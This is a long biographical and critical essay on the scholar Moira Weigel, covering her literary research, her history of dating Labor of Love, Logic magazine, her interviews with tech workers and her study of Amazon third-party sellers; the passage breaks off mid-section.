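# Moira Weigel: from comparative literature to technology criticism

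## Education, doctoral research and academic posts

Moira Weigel is an assistant professor of comparative literature at Harvard University who writes about communication technologies and the people who make, sell and use them. Comparative literature is the study of literature, and often of film and media, across languages and national traditions. Weigel trained in German, French, Spanish and Mandarin Chinese, and her publications range from an article on German Romanticism to research on Amazon sellers. Her first book, *Labor of Love* (2016), is a history of dating. Her second, *Voices from the Valley* (2020), is a collection of anonymous interviews with tech workers that she edited with Ben Tarnoff.

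Weigel is a literary scholar, but her name comes up in debates about Palantir, the American company that sells data-analysis software to governments, armies and businesses. This is largely because some powerful people in technology and politics have opinions about critical theory, which is social theory that aims to expose and help overcome domination as well as describe society. Its best-known exponents are the Frankfurt School, the thinkers associated with the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. According to The Nation (2025), the institute became the birthplace of critical theory only in the early 1930s, when Max Horkheimer became director. His circle included Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and Friedrich Pollock. Many people now use the term more loosely, for approaches that owe more to Nietzsche or Michel Foucault, so people arguing about "theory" may have different books in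 mind.

In *Hating Theory*, a lecture at Princeton, Weigel (2025) pointed out that the publisher Andrew Breitbart and the political strategist Steve Bannon were visibly fascinated by Adorno and Marcuse even before Donald Trump's first election. Prominent venture capitalists and chief executives in Silicon Valley have also offered readings of theory. Having read Adorno, preferably in German, helps in judging whether they have understood him. Weigel published an essay on Palantir and the Frankfurt School in 2020, and her two main lines of research are now online marketplaces and the history of exchange between critical theorists and computer scientists. Her work on AI came later and started mostly from questions about translation and trade.

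### Harvard, Cambridge and Yale

Weigel took a BA in German and English at Harvard in 2007 and an MPhil in Screen Media and Cultures at Cambridge in 2008, according to Harvard University's profile *Moira Weigel*. Weigel then entered Yale's joint doctoral program in comparative literature and film and media.

Yale lets doctoral students combine film and media studies with any of ten other disciplines, with supervision from both faculties. Yale University's current bulletin, *Film and Media Studies*, requires students on the combined track to take one specified film course and at least five more film and media seminars. For one of those seminars, the final paper must be on the history of film or media, or on how people write that history. The qualifying examinations follow the partner department's rules, with a member of the film faculty taking part. Both faculties then consider the dissertation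 prospectus. A term or two before submission, at least three faculty readers meet with the student for a "defense of method" and give advice on the nearly finished dissertation. The details may have differed when Weigel was a student. The general idea is that students learn to read closely across languages, as comparatists do, and to treat a film or a projector as a historical object with makers and users.

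The year of Weigel's doctorate is slightly uncertain. Harvard gives 2018, as does *Moira G Weigel*, a profile from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where she was later a member. An author note from her time at the Harvard Society of Fellows, reproduced in AbeBooks' *Moira Weigel*, gives 2017. Harvard and the Institute may well have both copied the year from Weigel's own CV, in which case their agreement adds little. One guess that would explain both dates is that she finished the dissertation in 2017 and Yale conferred the degree in 2018. The safer year to cite for the degree is 2018.

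### Animals, Benjamin and Kleist

None of Weigel's university biographies gives the title of her dissertation. The best guides to her interests as a doctoral student are the abstract of a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, from before spring 2016, and a January 2017 article on the German writer Heinrich von Kleist. It is unclear whether either came out of the dissertation.

The talk was about the "animal turn", a wave of scholarship on animals that had spread across many disciplines in the previous decade, and the "posthumanities", research that drops the assumption that human beings stand apart from animals and machines. In *The Impossible Elephant & Other Animal Attractions of Early Media Theory*, Weigel proposed that film scholars had something particular to add, because moving pictures have shown animals obsessively from the start. Eadweard Muybridge and Étienne-Jules Marey made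 studies of animals in motion before cinema, and Thomas Edison's company filmed the electrocution of an elephant. More recent examples include GoPro animals on YouTube and pugs on Instagram.

Others had already noticed the pattern, including the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg in 1916 and the French film theorist Raymond Bellour nearly a century later. Weigel argued that it has a cause. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, researchers on both sides of the Atlantic began to describe the mind in terms that fit animals as well as people. They wrote about impulses, excitations and reactions, where earlier writers had written about language, reason or spirit. Weigel argued that both the inventions that made film projection possible and the rise of posthumanist theory depended on this new account of the senses. She concluded that film and the posthumanities share an origin, and that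 media theory has always been a kind of animal studies.

The part about film is plausible. Projection relies on facts about the eye, such as the speed at which still images seem to fuse into movement, and an experimenter can measure that speed without asking what the viewer thinks. Marey was a physiologist, and Münsterberg ran a psychology laboratory at Harvard before writing one of the first books of film theory. The part about the posthumanities is harder to establish. Most posthumanist theory dates from the late twentieth century, and a vocabulary shared with early psychology does not prove descent unless someone can trace the steps between the two.

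Weigel approached that gap through Walter Benjamin, a German critic close to the Frankfurt School, whose 1930s essay on art in the age of mechanical reproduction is perhaps the most cited text in film and media studies. Benjamin thought that film trains its audience in the perceptions and reactions needed for life among machines. He called a film actor's work a "test performance", similar to a job applicant's aptitude test, because a crew of experts can stop the take and ask for another. Weigel wanted to read these passages alongside Benjamin's own writings on natural history and "creaturely" life, and alongside comparative psychology, the study of behavior across species, in which experimenters trained and tested dogs and rats. Benjamin also had a more hopeful idea, the "innervation of technology", a phrase Weigel took from the film scholar Miriam Hansen. It means roughly that people could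 take machines into their bodily life as if growing new nerves. Weigel asked how this differs from other kinds of experiment, or from animal play.

Weigel also complains in the abstract that critiques of humanism felt increasingly pointless to her when "corporate universities" were already taking apart the institutions that support the humanities. This was a pointed remark for an audience interested in the posthumanities, and it is an early sign of the attention to money and institutions that runs through her later work on technology companies.

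*Hamletkrisen* (Weigel, 2017), an article on Kleist, disputes two long-standing views. The first is that Kleist's writing is a reaction to Kant. Scholars speak of Kleist's "Kant crisis" because he wrote in letters of 1801 that Kant's philosophy had destroyed any hope of telling truth from appearance. He imagined people with green glass for eyes, who would have to judge that the whole world is green. The second view is that Shakespeare gave the German poets of Goethe's age a model of naturalness.

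Weigel set the letters beside the material history of the optical devices that Kleist kept mentioning, and concluded that the crisis was about media, meaning how an instrument or a language comes between a person and the world. She also suggested that Kleist was performing a crisis and had taken his cues from Hamlet. She then discussed the German translations of *Hamlet* by Christoph Martin Wieland and August Wilhelm Schlegel. In her reading, the play, which admirers hailed as a mirror held up to nature, constantly draws attention to the fact that perception and communication are never transparent. Finally, she found the same Hamlet-like worries in Kant's *Dreams of a Spirit-Seer*, published in 1766, eleven years before Kleist's birth.

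The old and new explanations of the crisis overlap more than they compete, since green glass is both an optical device and Kleist's illustration of Kant. Still, Weigel's article gives a reason to take the glass literally. More broadly, she criticized the habit of dividing literature into self-contained periods, which she found even among scholars who work with "discourse networks", the media theorist Friedrich Kittler's term for the techniques and institutions by which a culture stores and processes information. Her method of following an idea through the translations and devices that carried it can be applied with little change to a software executive who has read Adorno.

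### From the Society of Fellows back to Harvard's faculty

Weigel was a Junior Fellow of the Harvard Society of Fellows from 2017 to 2020. The society elects early-career scholars for three years, during which they can study in any department of the university, free from formal requirements. This probably suited someone moving from German literature toward research on the technology industry, because a newly hired assistant professor of German would have been under more pressure to keep publishing on writers such as Kleist. *Voices from the Valley* and the Palantir essay both appeared in 2020, and Weigel cofounded *Logic*, a magazine about technology. In 2020–2021 she held a fellowship at Data & Society, an independent non-profit institute that researches the social effects of data-driven technology and automation.

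Northeastern University in Boston hired Weigel, who has a doctorate in literature and film, as an assistant professor of communication studies in 2021. While still on its faculty, she became a member of the School of Social Science at the Institute for Advanced Study to work on a book about international online marketplaces and the "entrepreneurs, experts, and hustlers" who make them.

Weigel returned to literature in fall 2024, when she was appointed at Harvard, according to metaLAB's profile *Moira Weigel*. *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, a Harvard University lecture announcement, places her department at "the crossroads of multilingualism, literary study, and media history". That also fairly describes Weigel's training, so the move was less of a reversal than it looks. She is also an affiliate of Art, Film, and Visual Studies and a faculty associate of two Harvard centers, the Berkman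 Klein Center for Internet and Society and the Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies.

Several online biographies do not reflect the move. The Berkman Klein Center still describes the Northeastern job, and the Institute for Advanced Study still lists Weigel as a current member with Northeastern as her home institution. Microsoft Research's *AI & Society Fellows* also lists her at Northeastern, but it covers the 2024 fellows, and she was at Northeastern when that year began.

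### Language models and metaLAB

With that Microsoft fellowship, Weigel moved into research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Microsoft Research wanted qualitative social scientists to do fieldwork on how organizations adopt or reject generative AI. It expected most candidates to be extending existing work and was particularly interested in a few sectors, including retail and supply chains, so Weigel's marketplace research fitted well. According to the Fairbank Center's *An Wang Postdoctoral Fellowships*, she asked whether language models and text-to-image models are changing competition and cooperation along global supply chains, and how any change compares with older forms of translation. For instance, a language model can now write the product pages that a manufacturer in China needs to sell to American shoppers on Amazon.

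At Harvard, Weigel and the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei led a 2025–26 research group called "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Society in Global China", with funding for two postdoctoral fellows. The group planned to study the spread of Chinese AI abroad, its adoption across industries, its effects on work, and the history of translation as a background to language models. The fellows, Jack Linzhou Xing and Yolanda Yuxing Zhang, presented papers at a workshop on March 13, 2026, whose program appears in the Fairbank Center's *Technology and Society in/through Global China*. Xing spoke about the ride-hailing company Didi and its dependence on the Chinese state, and Zhang about platform supply chains. Weigel took part in the opening forum and was a discussant for both papers. Judging by their titles, the papers were more about platforms than AI, though Xing's project at the center is on autonomous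 vehicles.

In the same academic year, Weigel also hosted a speaker series called "Forms of Intelligence". metaLAB's *Narrative Intelligence* (2025) makes a practical case for the series, arguing that engineers who build text and image models need people who know about languages, translation, aesthetics and archives, because that knowledge bears on datasets, tokenization (the way a model's software cuts text into units) and the benchmarks used to judge results. Each talk was to start from a concept that the humanities and AI research both use, often in different senses, in the hope that the shared term would get people from the two fields talking.

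Dennis Yi Tenen of Columbia University opened the series in September 2025 with the shared past of literature and computer science, from medieval Arabic philosophy to missile-defense systems trained on Russian folktales. He then presented new work that has language models talk to one another to study how they persuade. In March 2026 Markus Krajewski of the University of Basel gave a Harvard University talk, *How to Communicate with Wood* (2026), on the wood-and-paper apparatus in which Leibniz, Goethe and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann stored their collected knowledge. Rita Raley of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who spoke in April, was much more critical of the enterprise. Raley argued in the abstract for the talk that the way developers optimize language models suppresses what makes human language worth reading. If that is right, better datasets and benchmarks from literature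 scholars would not solve the problem, and might only make the optimization more efficient.

In September 2026 Weigel became co-director of metaLAB, a Harvard group that works across the arts, humanities and technology, alongside its founder, the cultural historian Jeffrey Schnapp. She is on leave from her professorship in 2026–27.

Weigel has published few results on language models so far. The selected publications on Harvard University's site run to October 2026 and include no article on the subject, though shorter pieces may exist outside the selection. The latest entries are the essay *Hating Theory Today*, a history of "sponsored entrepreneurship" from Amway to Uber that Weigel wrote with L. D. Cameron, and a 2025 article on Chinese and Indian goods on Amazon. Weigel's book in progress, with the working title *Third Party*, is about marketplaces.

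## Labor of Love: a cultural history of dating

Weigel began researching dating in about 2012, as a graduate student at Yale, because journalists kept declaring it dead. She later told the philosopher Carrie Jenkins on the podcast *Labels of Love* (*Season 1, Episode 8*) that within a couple of months she had come across an article called "The End of Men", a book called *The End of Sex* and a New York Times piece called "The End of Courtship". Commentators were also saying that the recession had hurt men more than women. Dating apps were new. Grindr, for men seeking men nearby, launched in 2009, and Tinder in 2012. In Vice's *how dating came to suck so much*, an interview about the book, Weigel recalled that journalists mourned "traditional dating" without ever defining it.

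Weigel also had a personal reason for writing the book. It opens with a walk she took in New York at 26 with an older man who could not choose between her and an ex-girlfriend. She asked him what she should want. By her own account, she had spent years trying to win men's approval, in her studies as well as in love, and had never considered what she wanted.

### The joint essays with Mal Ahern

Farrar, Straus and Giroux published *Labor of Love: The Invention of Dating* in May 2016 under Weigel's name alone, but the book grew out of work with her friend Mal Ahern. The New Inquiry's *Moira Weigel and Mal Ahern* describes Ahern as a graduate student in film studies and history of art at Yale. The two wrote at least three essays together in 2013 and 2014.

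The first, "Further Materials Toward a Theory of the Man-Child", was about recession-era books that set hapless men beside competent women. Weigel and Ahern asked whether women did better in the new economy because they were easier to exploit. When GameDesignerBen (2013) posted a link to the essay on the forum MetaFilter, many commenters complained that they could not get through the prose.

The second essay, *Dating in the Expanded Field* (2014), already contains the outline of the book. Before dating, middle-class Americans courted by "calling". A young woman invited a suitable man to her family's parlor, where her female relatives kept watch. In the early twentieth century, men began taking women out to places where the man paid. The essay argues that calling was a rehearsal for marriage, while dating trained people for life as consumers. Much of the rest is a parody of structuralist diagrams,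 and the last line is a request for a history of dating.

In *Survival of the Sexiest*, from September 2014, Weigel and Ahern discussed evolutionary psychology, which explains present-day behavior by what helped prehistoric people to reproduce. They thought its popularity had more to do with the economy than with the evidence. Herbert Spencer's version of evolution looked like Victorian industrial competition, E. O. Wilson's cooperative insects arrived in the age of the corporation, and the hunter-gatherers in the theory's 1990s version looked like freelancers. Weigel's book likewise uses the economy to explain courtship.

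The change from two authors to one is poorly documented. Ahern's contributor note in The Nation, where her latest piece is from October 2014, lists her as writing *Labors of Love* with Weigel. Weigel's note there, where her latest piece is from May 2015, gives the same title and publisher but no co-author. Ahern may have left the project between those dates, but two loosely worded notes are weak evidence, and neither gives a reason. There was no visible falling-out. In a New Statesman conversation with Laurie Penny, Weigel said the book came directly out of their joint essays and that she had dedicated it partly to Ahern. She was discouraged that reviewers picked up the few sentences about her marriage on the last page and ignored the longer passage about Ahern just before them.

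### Courtship moves to the marketplace

Weigel defines dating as what courtship becomes once it enters the free market, a definition that the New York Journal of Books reviewer of *Labor of Love* highlighted. Her explanation begins with the jobs that young women took in the late nineteenth century after moving to American cities from farms, small towns and Europe. With no parlor for receiving visitors and no relatives watching, they met men in streets, dance halls and restaurants. Men paid because they earned far more. The word "date" first appeared in print in this sense in 1896, spoken by a working-class man, and the middle class took up the practice later. Weigel places the turning point just after the First World War, when the *Ladies' Home Journal* ran a story about a sorority member who went on dates.

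The move also changed who had a stake in the outcome, which Weigel explained to Jenkins using Jane Austen. Elizabeth Bennet's mother stands to gain if Mr. Darcy proposes, whereas a bartender does best if both customers are back next week, still single. Weigel thinks the same holds for the companies behind dating apps, which make money while people keep using them. This is the most useful step in the argument because it identifies a specific business interest in keeping people dating, which goes further than the common remark that love and money mix.

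In Weigel's account, dating changes as work changes. In The Harvard Crimson's *Moira G. Weigel ’07 on the “Tinder Apocalypse”*, she pointed out that "I'll pick you up at 6" made sense when people got off work at a fixed hour, and that the late-night text "u up?" suits people who never quite get off work. Students in the 1920s and 1930s competed for popularity by going out and dancing with many partners, while postwar teenagers "went steady" with one. Weigel links the hookups of recent decades to short contracts and flexible hours, and compares dating today to an unpaid internship.

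"Labor" in the title covers the time and money that go into clothes, make-up and profiles. It also covers emotional labor, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for managing one's feelings as part of a job, a concept she developed by studying flight attendants and debt collectors. Weigel argues that women do most of this work in courtship and must also hide the effort.

People have declared a crisis at every stage in the history of dating. Around the First World War, they lamented that young men no longer called on young women. In the 1940s and 1950s, Catholic schools expelled pupils for going steady, a habit that later writers remembered as innocent. Weigel thinks the alarm recurs because it helps sell things, and because people who complain about dating are usually objecting that men and women are not behaving as men and women should.

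### Charity Girls and video libraries

The book's account of early dating centers on "treating", in which a man paid for a woman's evening out. Women in city jobs earned less than half of what men earned in the same positions, and many could afford to go out only if a man treated them. Women who accepted became known as Charity Girls. Lewis (2016), in *On the Future Genealogy of the Date*, a long and admiring Marxist-feminist review, quotes Weigel's evidence about them. A 1916 dictionary of sexual slang defined a Charity Girl as a woman who gave her favors without a price. By the 1920s, prostitutes at the Strand Hotel in New York were complaining that such women were putting them out of business. Unlike prostitutes, Charity Girls accepted dinner or a ticket but never money. The authorities often ignored this distinction, and the police arrested many early daters. In 1910 the federal Bureau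 of Investigation warned women that dates with strangers could lead to disease and death.

In its blurb, Pan Macmillan turns this into the claim that dating began "as prostitution", which is stronger than what Weigel shows. An arrest is good evidence of how a policeman saw a woman at a restaurant table, but weak evidence of what she and her companion thought they were doing. The word "many" is also too vague to show how risky an ordinary date was. The case does establish that exchanging a meal for company looked scandalous when it was new, and that within a few decades it had become the respectable custom that later critics accused the young of abandoning.

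Much later, in the 1980s, people who tried video dating recorded VHS tapes of themselves and filed them in a library, where other members could search for the traits they wanted. Weigel described these libraries again in Harvard Gazette's *Tech has changed. Dating?* (2025) as forerunners of the apps. Newspaper personal ads were older still, and the first versions of Match.com and OkCupid sorted people by multiple-choice questionnaires. Some people therefore wanted a large, searchable selection of partners before the software existed. It is less clear how many did, since Weigel also says that video dating carried a stigma.

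In a June 2016 talk at the University of California, Santa Cruz, Weigel also traced the social history of searching for partners by trait. Shopgirls around 1900 studied their wealthy customers to learn how to dress and behave. App users list their favorite bands and books, and the lists determine who finds them. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's argument that taste marks class, Weigel asked whether "likes" now sort people by class, as families and schools used to. Sociologists have found that even on Tinder, where people judge mostly by photographs, users tend to choose partners of similar background and education. That finding fits Weigel's suggestion, but people who live and work among their own class would show some of the same pattern without lists.

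### What advice books can show

The Kirkus review of *Labor of Love* lists the book's sources as self-help books, films, television, popular songs, earlier histories of courtship, and interviews with daters and experts. Weigel told Jenkins that she had read roughly a hundred years of dating advice.

An advice book is good evidence of what its author thought worried readers and what its publisher thought would sell. Such books told women for almost a century to hide their feelings so as not to frighten men off, which is evidence of a lasting norm but not of how many women followed it. The warnings may even suggest that some women didn't, because there is little reason to warn against something no one does. Films and songs are limited as evidence in a similar way, because a couple who meet and marry without trouble make a poor plot.

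This affects Weigel's two main claims differently. Published sources can directly support the claim that every generation announced a crisis, because it is about what people published. She told the Gazette that she had found no period in which people said dating was fine, but that may be partly because contented people rarely write to advice columns. The claim that work and consumption shaped what couples did needs evidence about couples. It is strongest for the early period, where there is evidence on wages, migration and arrests, and weaker for the postwar decades, where more of the argument rests on resemblances between dating and work or consumption.

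### What the reviewers disputed

Most reviewers liked the book. Lewis admired the archival work, and Publishers Weekly's *Labor of Love* (2016) praised its attack on self-help writers for teaching readers to adapt to the world without ever suggesting that two people might change it. Ward (2017), in *Technology’s Role in the Consumption of Love*, recommended it to other doctoral students as a model of research for a general audience. The Guardian's reviewer was less enthusiastic and gave it three stars, according to the reprint in South China Morning Post's *Book review*.

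Several reviewers noted that the book deals mostly with white, straight, middle-class Americans, and Moore (2016), in *Book Review*, hoped that later studies would look further. The New Republic's reviewer said that Weigel acknowledges this limit in the book, and Lewis thought the skew relatively slight, given the passages on Harlem and on gay life. McKernan's review, *Labor of Love*, also praised those passages, but objected that Weigel wrote about the safety of gay bars and the pleasures of consensual hookups while avoiding rape and violence. The omission matters in a book about the burdens dating places on women.

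Penny complained that the book is very American, and in particular very New York. Penny said the British hardly date at all. Weigel conceded that she had not covered other countries, and answered that America invented dating because it invented the consumer capitalism behind it. But Britain also had shopgirls, department stores and dance halls, so if Penny is right about the British, paid work and shopping cannot be the whole explanation. Weigel also mentioned the immigrant working-class culture of American cities as a possible factor, but testing that would require a comparison the book does not make.

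The most damaging review was the political scientist Jonathan Marks's "How to Win a Date With Karl Marx", in the *Washington Examiner*. Marks compared Weigel's account with one of her own sources, Beth Bailey's 1988 history *From Front Porch to Back Seat*. Weigel writes that calling made men the pursuers and women the objects of desire, and that dating inherited this idea of female passivity. But Bailey had found that women ran the calling system. They issued the invitations, and it was improper for a man to take the initiative. Men gained the initiative only when courtship came to depend on their money.

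Marks has a point here, and Weigel's earlier work supports him. In the 2014 essay, she and Ahern said that women extended the invitations under calling, and that the man on a date paid and "therefore called the shots". This version is closer to Bailey's, and it is a better economic argument because it explains the shift in power by who was paying. But it weakens the book's claim that women today are still struggling with a passivity that goes back to the Victorian parlor.

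Marks also thought that Weigel reduced everything to commerce. In the book, going steady spreads alongside the postwar habit of buying things, enjoying them for a while and replacing them. Bailey argued instead that young people after the war wanted security and closeness. Weigel does have firmer explanations than the analogy. As Lidija Haas noted in a Harper's review, excerpted in e-flux Conversations' *On the labor of dating*, Weigel cites a wartime shortage of men and, above all, postwar teenagers' new spending money. That money explains why teenagers went out more often, but Bailey explains more convincingly why they kept going out with the same person.

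Weigel connects the rise of hooking up to the first tech boom. Marks replied that the phrase was apparently college slang by the mid-1980s, and that one could just as easily blame the greed of the Reagan years. This is awkward for Weigel, because she and Ahern had made much the same criticism of evolutionary psychology. They objected that nobody could prove its explanations wrong, and cited the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who called such explanations "Just So Stories". A historian can always find something in a decade's economy to explain its romantic customs. Stronger evidence would be, for instance, a finding that people in insecure jobs hook up more than people of the same age in secure ones.

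The New Republic's reviewer found the analysis convincing but its effect alienating, and asked where happiness and desire fit if dating is a series of trades. The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books added that marriage has always been transactional, citing dowries and bride-prices. Weigel agrees about marriage, and told the Gazette that it was once quite rational for a farmer's daughter to marry the man next door and merge the land. She claims that dating turned the search itself into something people pay for. But she doesn't think love is only a market. She told Vice that something in it escapes capitalism, and the book's stated aim is to "reclaim" the labor of love and share it equally. That sentence comes near the end, on page 266, so readers may mostly remember the economic analysis before it. Haas wanted Weigel to spell out what a better kind of love would look like, and Marks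 found the closing vision abstract. Weigel was a bit more concrete with Penny, saying that the work belongs among friends and communities as well as couples.

### Matching algorithms and chatbot partners

By 2025, when the Gazette interviewed Weigel, people's worries about dating had shifted to algorithms and chatbots. Weigel answered with the same history and warned against technological determinism, the view that technology by itself drives cultural and social change. She said the idea of choosing a partner through chance meetings and personal attraction is fairly new. It spread in Europe and the United States in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and with it came the view that love is the opposite of calculation. Dating apps conflict with that ideal because their algorithms calculate, though a matchmaking parent of an earlier age might not have found them odd.

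Weigel accepts that technology matters. In the 1990s, people thought of the internet as a separate world they entered through a desktop computer, and romances begun there seemed unreal. Phones ended that separation. Someone can now look for a partner between answering a work email and ordering a burrito, and Weigel thinks this removed much of the stigma of searching deliberately. Ward goes further than Weigel, concluding in a review that technology merely gives people new ways to do what they have always done. That is too strong, because members of the video library decided which traits to look for, whereas a current app also learns from how its users behave and may sort people by preferences they never stated.

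Weigel had heard only anecdotally of people using AI chatbots to write large numbers of messages or to sort the ones they received. She compared this to the virtual dating assistants some people already hired, and to matchmakers before them. She related chatbot girlfriends and boyfriends, such as the company Replika's, to earlier stories: Pygmalion and his statue, the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", and films from *Metropolis* to *Her*. In these stories a person, usually a man, builds the ideal partner, and the dream usually turns into a nightmare.

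The stories are good evidence that the fantasy is old and that people can become deeply attached to things they have made, but they don't show how many people now prefer a chatbot to a date, or how this affects them. They also leave out the business side, where Weigel's argument about bars and apps would be more help. Pygmalion made his statue himself and didn't have to keep paying for it. A company that sells chatbot partners does well as long as its customers keep talking to them, so it has even less reason than a bartender to want those customers to meet someone.

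## The turn to technology: interviews with tech workers and Amazon sellers

In July 2015, ten months before *Labor of Love* came out, Weigel published *Fitted*, an essay in The New Inquiry about her FitBit, a small sensor that counts steps. Like the book, *Fitted* is about love turning into work, but it focuses on a gadget and draws mainly on Weigel's own experience. The company recommended 10,000 steps a day, and she aimed for 15,000.

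Weigel compares the FitBit to two older ways of giving an account of oneself. At twelve she prepared for her first Catholic confession by listing her sins, and later a therapist pressed her to name her feelings out loud. She thinks each practice helps shape the person who takes part, because people learn who they are by reporting what they did in a set form. The FitBit's form is very narrow, and it records a spring run with two friends and half an hour of jumping jacks alone in a bathroom as the same kind of number. An acquaintance who left hers in a pair of jeans got a badge while it was in the dryer.

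Weigel concludes that FitBit users are fundamentally alone and can relate to one another only by competing, but one of her anecdotes conflicts with this. A friend's mother had linked her FitBit to that of a son who had moved to Arizona. When she woke at night and saw that he had added a mile, she paced the apartment until she was ahead. She was competing, but Weigel adds that the device also kept her feeling close to him. The essay draws on Weigel's experience, friends' stories and the company's advertising, which is enough to describe how using a tracker can feel but not to show how many users feel that way.

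She was already spending much of her time in San Francisco and moved there when her husband, Ben Tarnoff, took an engineering job. In a 2017 Harvard Magazine article, *Logic Is a Little Magazine That Asks Big Questions*, she said she had started writing more about technology over the past year or so "without really even noticing". The FitBit essay suggests the change began a little earlier.

### Logic magazine

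Weigel and Tarnoff decided in 2016 to start *Logic* with Jim Fingal and Christa Hartsock. All four had gone to Harvard, and Weigel was the only one without a background in the tech industry. Xiaowei Wang, the art director, also signed the first issue's opening letter, which is probably why some accounts list four founders and others five.

Logic's manifesto, *Disruption*, calls most tech writing "shallow and pointless". The editors blamed the conditions of the job. Reporters on same-day deadlines use the anecdotes about founders that communications teams supply. Publications need stories that people will share, so they portray technology as either heroic or monstrous and keep writing about the same few people. The magazine's founders wanted to ask how a tool works, who pays for it and whom it makes poorer. Weigel told Leonard, in *A New Tech Magazine For A New Movement*, that they saw a gap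 "somewhere between TechCrunch and Jonathan Franzen", between a start-up news site and a novelist who dislikes the internet.

Donald Trump won the presidency before the first issue came out. In the opening letter, *hello world*, Fingal, Hartsock and colleagues admitted that a technology magazine had briefly seemed pointless. They decided that it mattered more now, because social media had spread Trump's rhetoric and his administration would use databases and drones against the people it targeted. They also announced *Tech Against Trump*, a short book about resistance among tech workers, which appeared in 2017. Wendy Liu, a former Google intern and start-up founder, cites the book in *Abolish Silicon Valley*, a memoir of her turn to socialism.

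The first issue, *Intelligence*, had a print run of 500. The editors financed the magazine from their savings, and more than 60 percent of the first issue's costs went to writers. By early 2021 they had published twelve issues, and none of the editors worked on the magazine full time. According to The Stanford Daily's *'Be shameless'* (2021), when one Harvard law professor did not answer Weigel's emails, she recruited him by sitting in on his seminar and asking him in front of the class.

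In December 2022, Abdurahman and Wang (2022) announced in *Logic(s)* that they would take over the magazine's leadership in January 2023. Its only revenue came from subscriptions, the core team was mostly unpaid, and burnout was a constant worry. Under the new name *Logic(s)*, they planned more coverage of Africa and Asia, and of government software such as the systems that decide who qualifies for Medicaid. The founders had attributed shallow journalism to a lack of time and money, but they never solved that problem for themselves, and could pay their writers partly because they took no pay.

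### Voices from the Valley

*Logic*'s first issue included a long conversation with an anonymous data scientist. Weigel and Tarnoff later made a book of seven such interviews, *Voices from the Valley* (2020), with a start-up founder, a Google engineer, a data scientist, a technical writer, a public-relations specialist, a cook and a massage therapist. The interviewees are anonymous largely because big tech companies make their employees sign non-disclosure agreements.

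The technical writer's story suggests another reason. She lost her job after her boss began to suspect she was pregnant. He eliminated the position instead of firing her, which made discrimination harder to prove, and she decided not to sue because the industry is small and she didn't want a reputation for being difficult. A researcher looking through court records would not have found this case. But readers can't check her account, since they have only her side and don't know which company to ask.

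The massage therapist worked for a subcontractor on a tech campus. She thought the cafeteria staff needed massages more than the programmers did, but she could treat only full-time employees. Long interviews are the best way to find this kind of detail. One interview is decent evidence that such a rule existed on one campus, and it shows what working under it was like, but only a survey could establish how common the rule was.

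The New York Times and The Nation reviewed the book favorably, according to Data & Society's biography of Weigel. New Books Network describes it as "comprehensive", but seven interviews can't be comprehensive. The media scholar Tamara Kneese was more critical in *Our Silicon Valley, Ourselves*. She pointed out that the book leaves out gig workers and warehouse workers, although they belong to the same labor movement as the engineers. She also found the interviews so trimmed, and so full of punchy subheadings, that it was hard to tell whether the workers or the editors were speaking. That objection is fair if anyone wants to use the interviews as data. Publishing full transcripts would answer it, but would also make the speakers easier to identify.

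Kneese also questioned the purpose of such books. Anyone who has visited a tech campus has seen the cooks and janitors, so it isn't obvious who needs a book to reveal them. The interview with the cook partly answers this. The cook describes engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition coming to union negotiations to support subcontracted colleagues. Those engineers had presumably seen the cafeteria staff every day before they thought of them as co-workers.

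### From engineers to sellers

Weigel first planned to study Amazon in the same way. She had become curious about the company while investigating right-wing books on its publishing platform, and she interviewed a few of its engineers. Each knew one small part well, such as the software that decides which search results to show in which country under local product-safety laws. She explained in Tech Won't Save Us' *How Amazon Reshapes Small Business to Serve Itself* that she changed her plan because a single mother in North Carolina who has to work out several times a week which goods from Target will sell for more on Amazon may understand the whole system better than an engineer in Seattle.

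That woman is a third-party seller, an independent business that sells its goods through a marketplace platform. Such a platform is an online service, like Amazon's store, where outside businesses sell to the public. Amazon also sells goods it has bought itself, and shoppers often can't tell the difference, because both kinds may arrive in an Amazon box. But a third-party seller's goods never belong to Amazon, even while they are in its warehouse. Independent sellers now account for more than 60 percent of sales in the store, according to Amazon (2026).

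Weigel began this research shortly before the pandemic, on a Data & Society fellowship in "sociotechnical security". Computer security mostly means keeping intruders out of a system, but sociotechnical security also covers people who do harm by using a system's ordinary features. Amazon's sellers turned out to know a lot about this kind of harm. In *Amazon's Trickle-Down Monopoly*, which Data & Society published in January 2023, Weigel (2023) argued that Amazon has transformed small businesses more than it has simply helped or hurt them.

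Weigel wanted a random sample of sellers. She told Hendrix (2023), in *The People Powering Amazon's Trickle Down Monopoly*, that she and Francis Tseng collected contact details for 5,000 or 10,000 of them, but their attempt to reach them at random failed completely. After some months she got to know a few well-connected people, who introduced her to others, who suggested more. Jacobin's *Amazon Increasingly Sets the Conditions of Global Commerce* (2023) gives the total as forty current and former sellers in the United States, Singapore, Hong Kong and China, though Weigel has also spoken of about 45. According to Northeastern University's *Amazon is transforming what a small business is*, she and a graduate assistant, Zhaozhou Dai, spent two years on the work.

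Analysts estimated that Amazon had about six million active sellers in 2021, so forty interviews can't establish percentages for sellers as a whole. Weigel's use of referrals to find sellers is a bigger problem than the small number, because it affects her main finding. She had expected to meet shopkeepers who had gone online, but nearly everyone she met had designed a business for Amazon, and most did more than 90 percent of their sales there. A shoe shop that sells a few pairs a week on Amazon probably has no contact with the circles through which she found people, so she could have missed many such shops.

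An Amazon spokesperson raised a related objection in Vice's *Amazon Is Now a 'Para-State' Governing Global Commerce, Researcher Says*, saying that most of its sellers use more than one channel, such as their own websites or other retailers. This may well be true, and it fits what Weigel heard. Some of her interviewees had their own web stores and sold a little through Walmart and Home Depot, but still did about 95 percent of their business on Amazon. Figures on how much sellers earn from each channel would settle the question, but the spokesperson gave none.

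### Wild West and Jungle

English-speaking sellers who lived far apart kept using the same names for periods in the marketplace's history. In the "Old Times", after Amazon opened its store to outside sellers in 2000, the marketplace worked like a catalog. Amazon passed on each order by email or even fax, and the seller mailed the goods.

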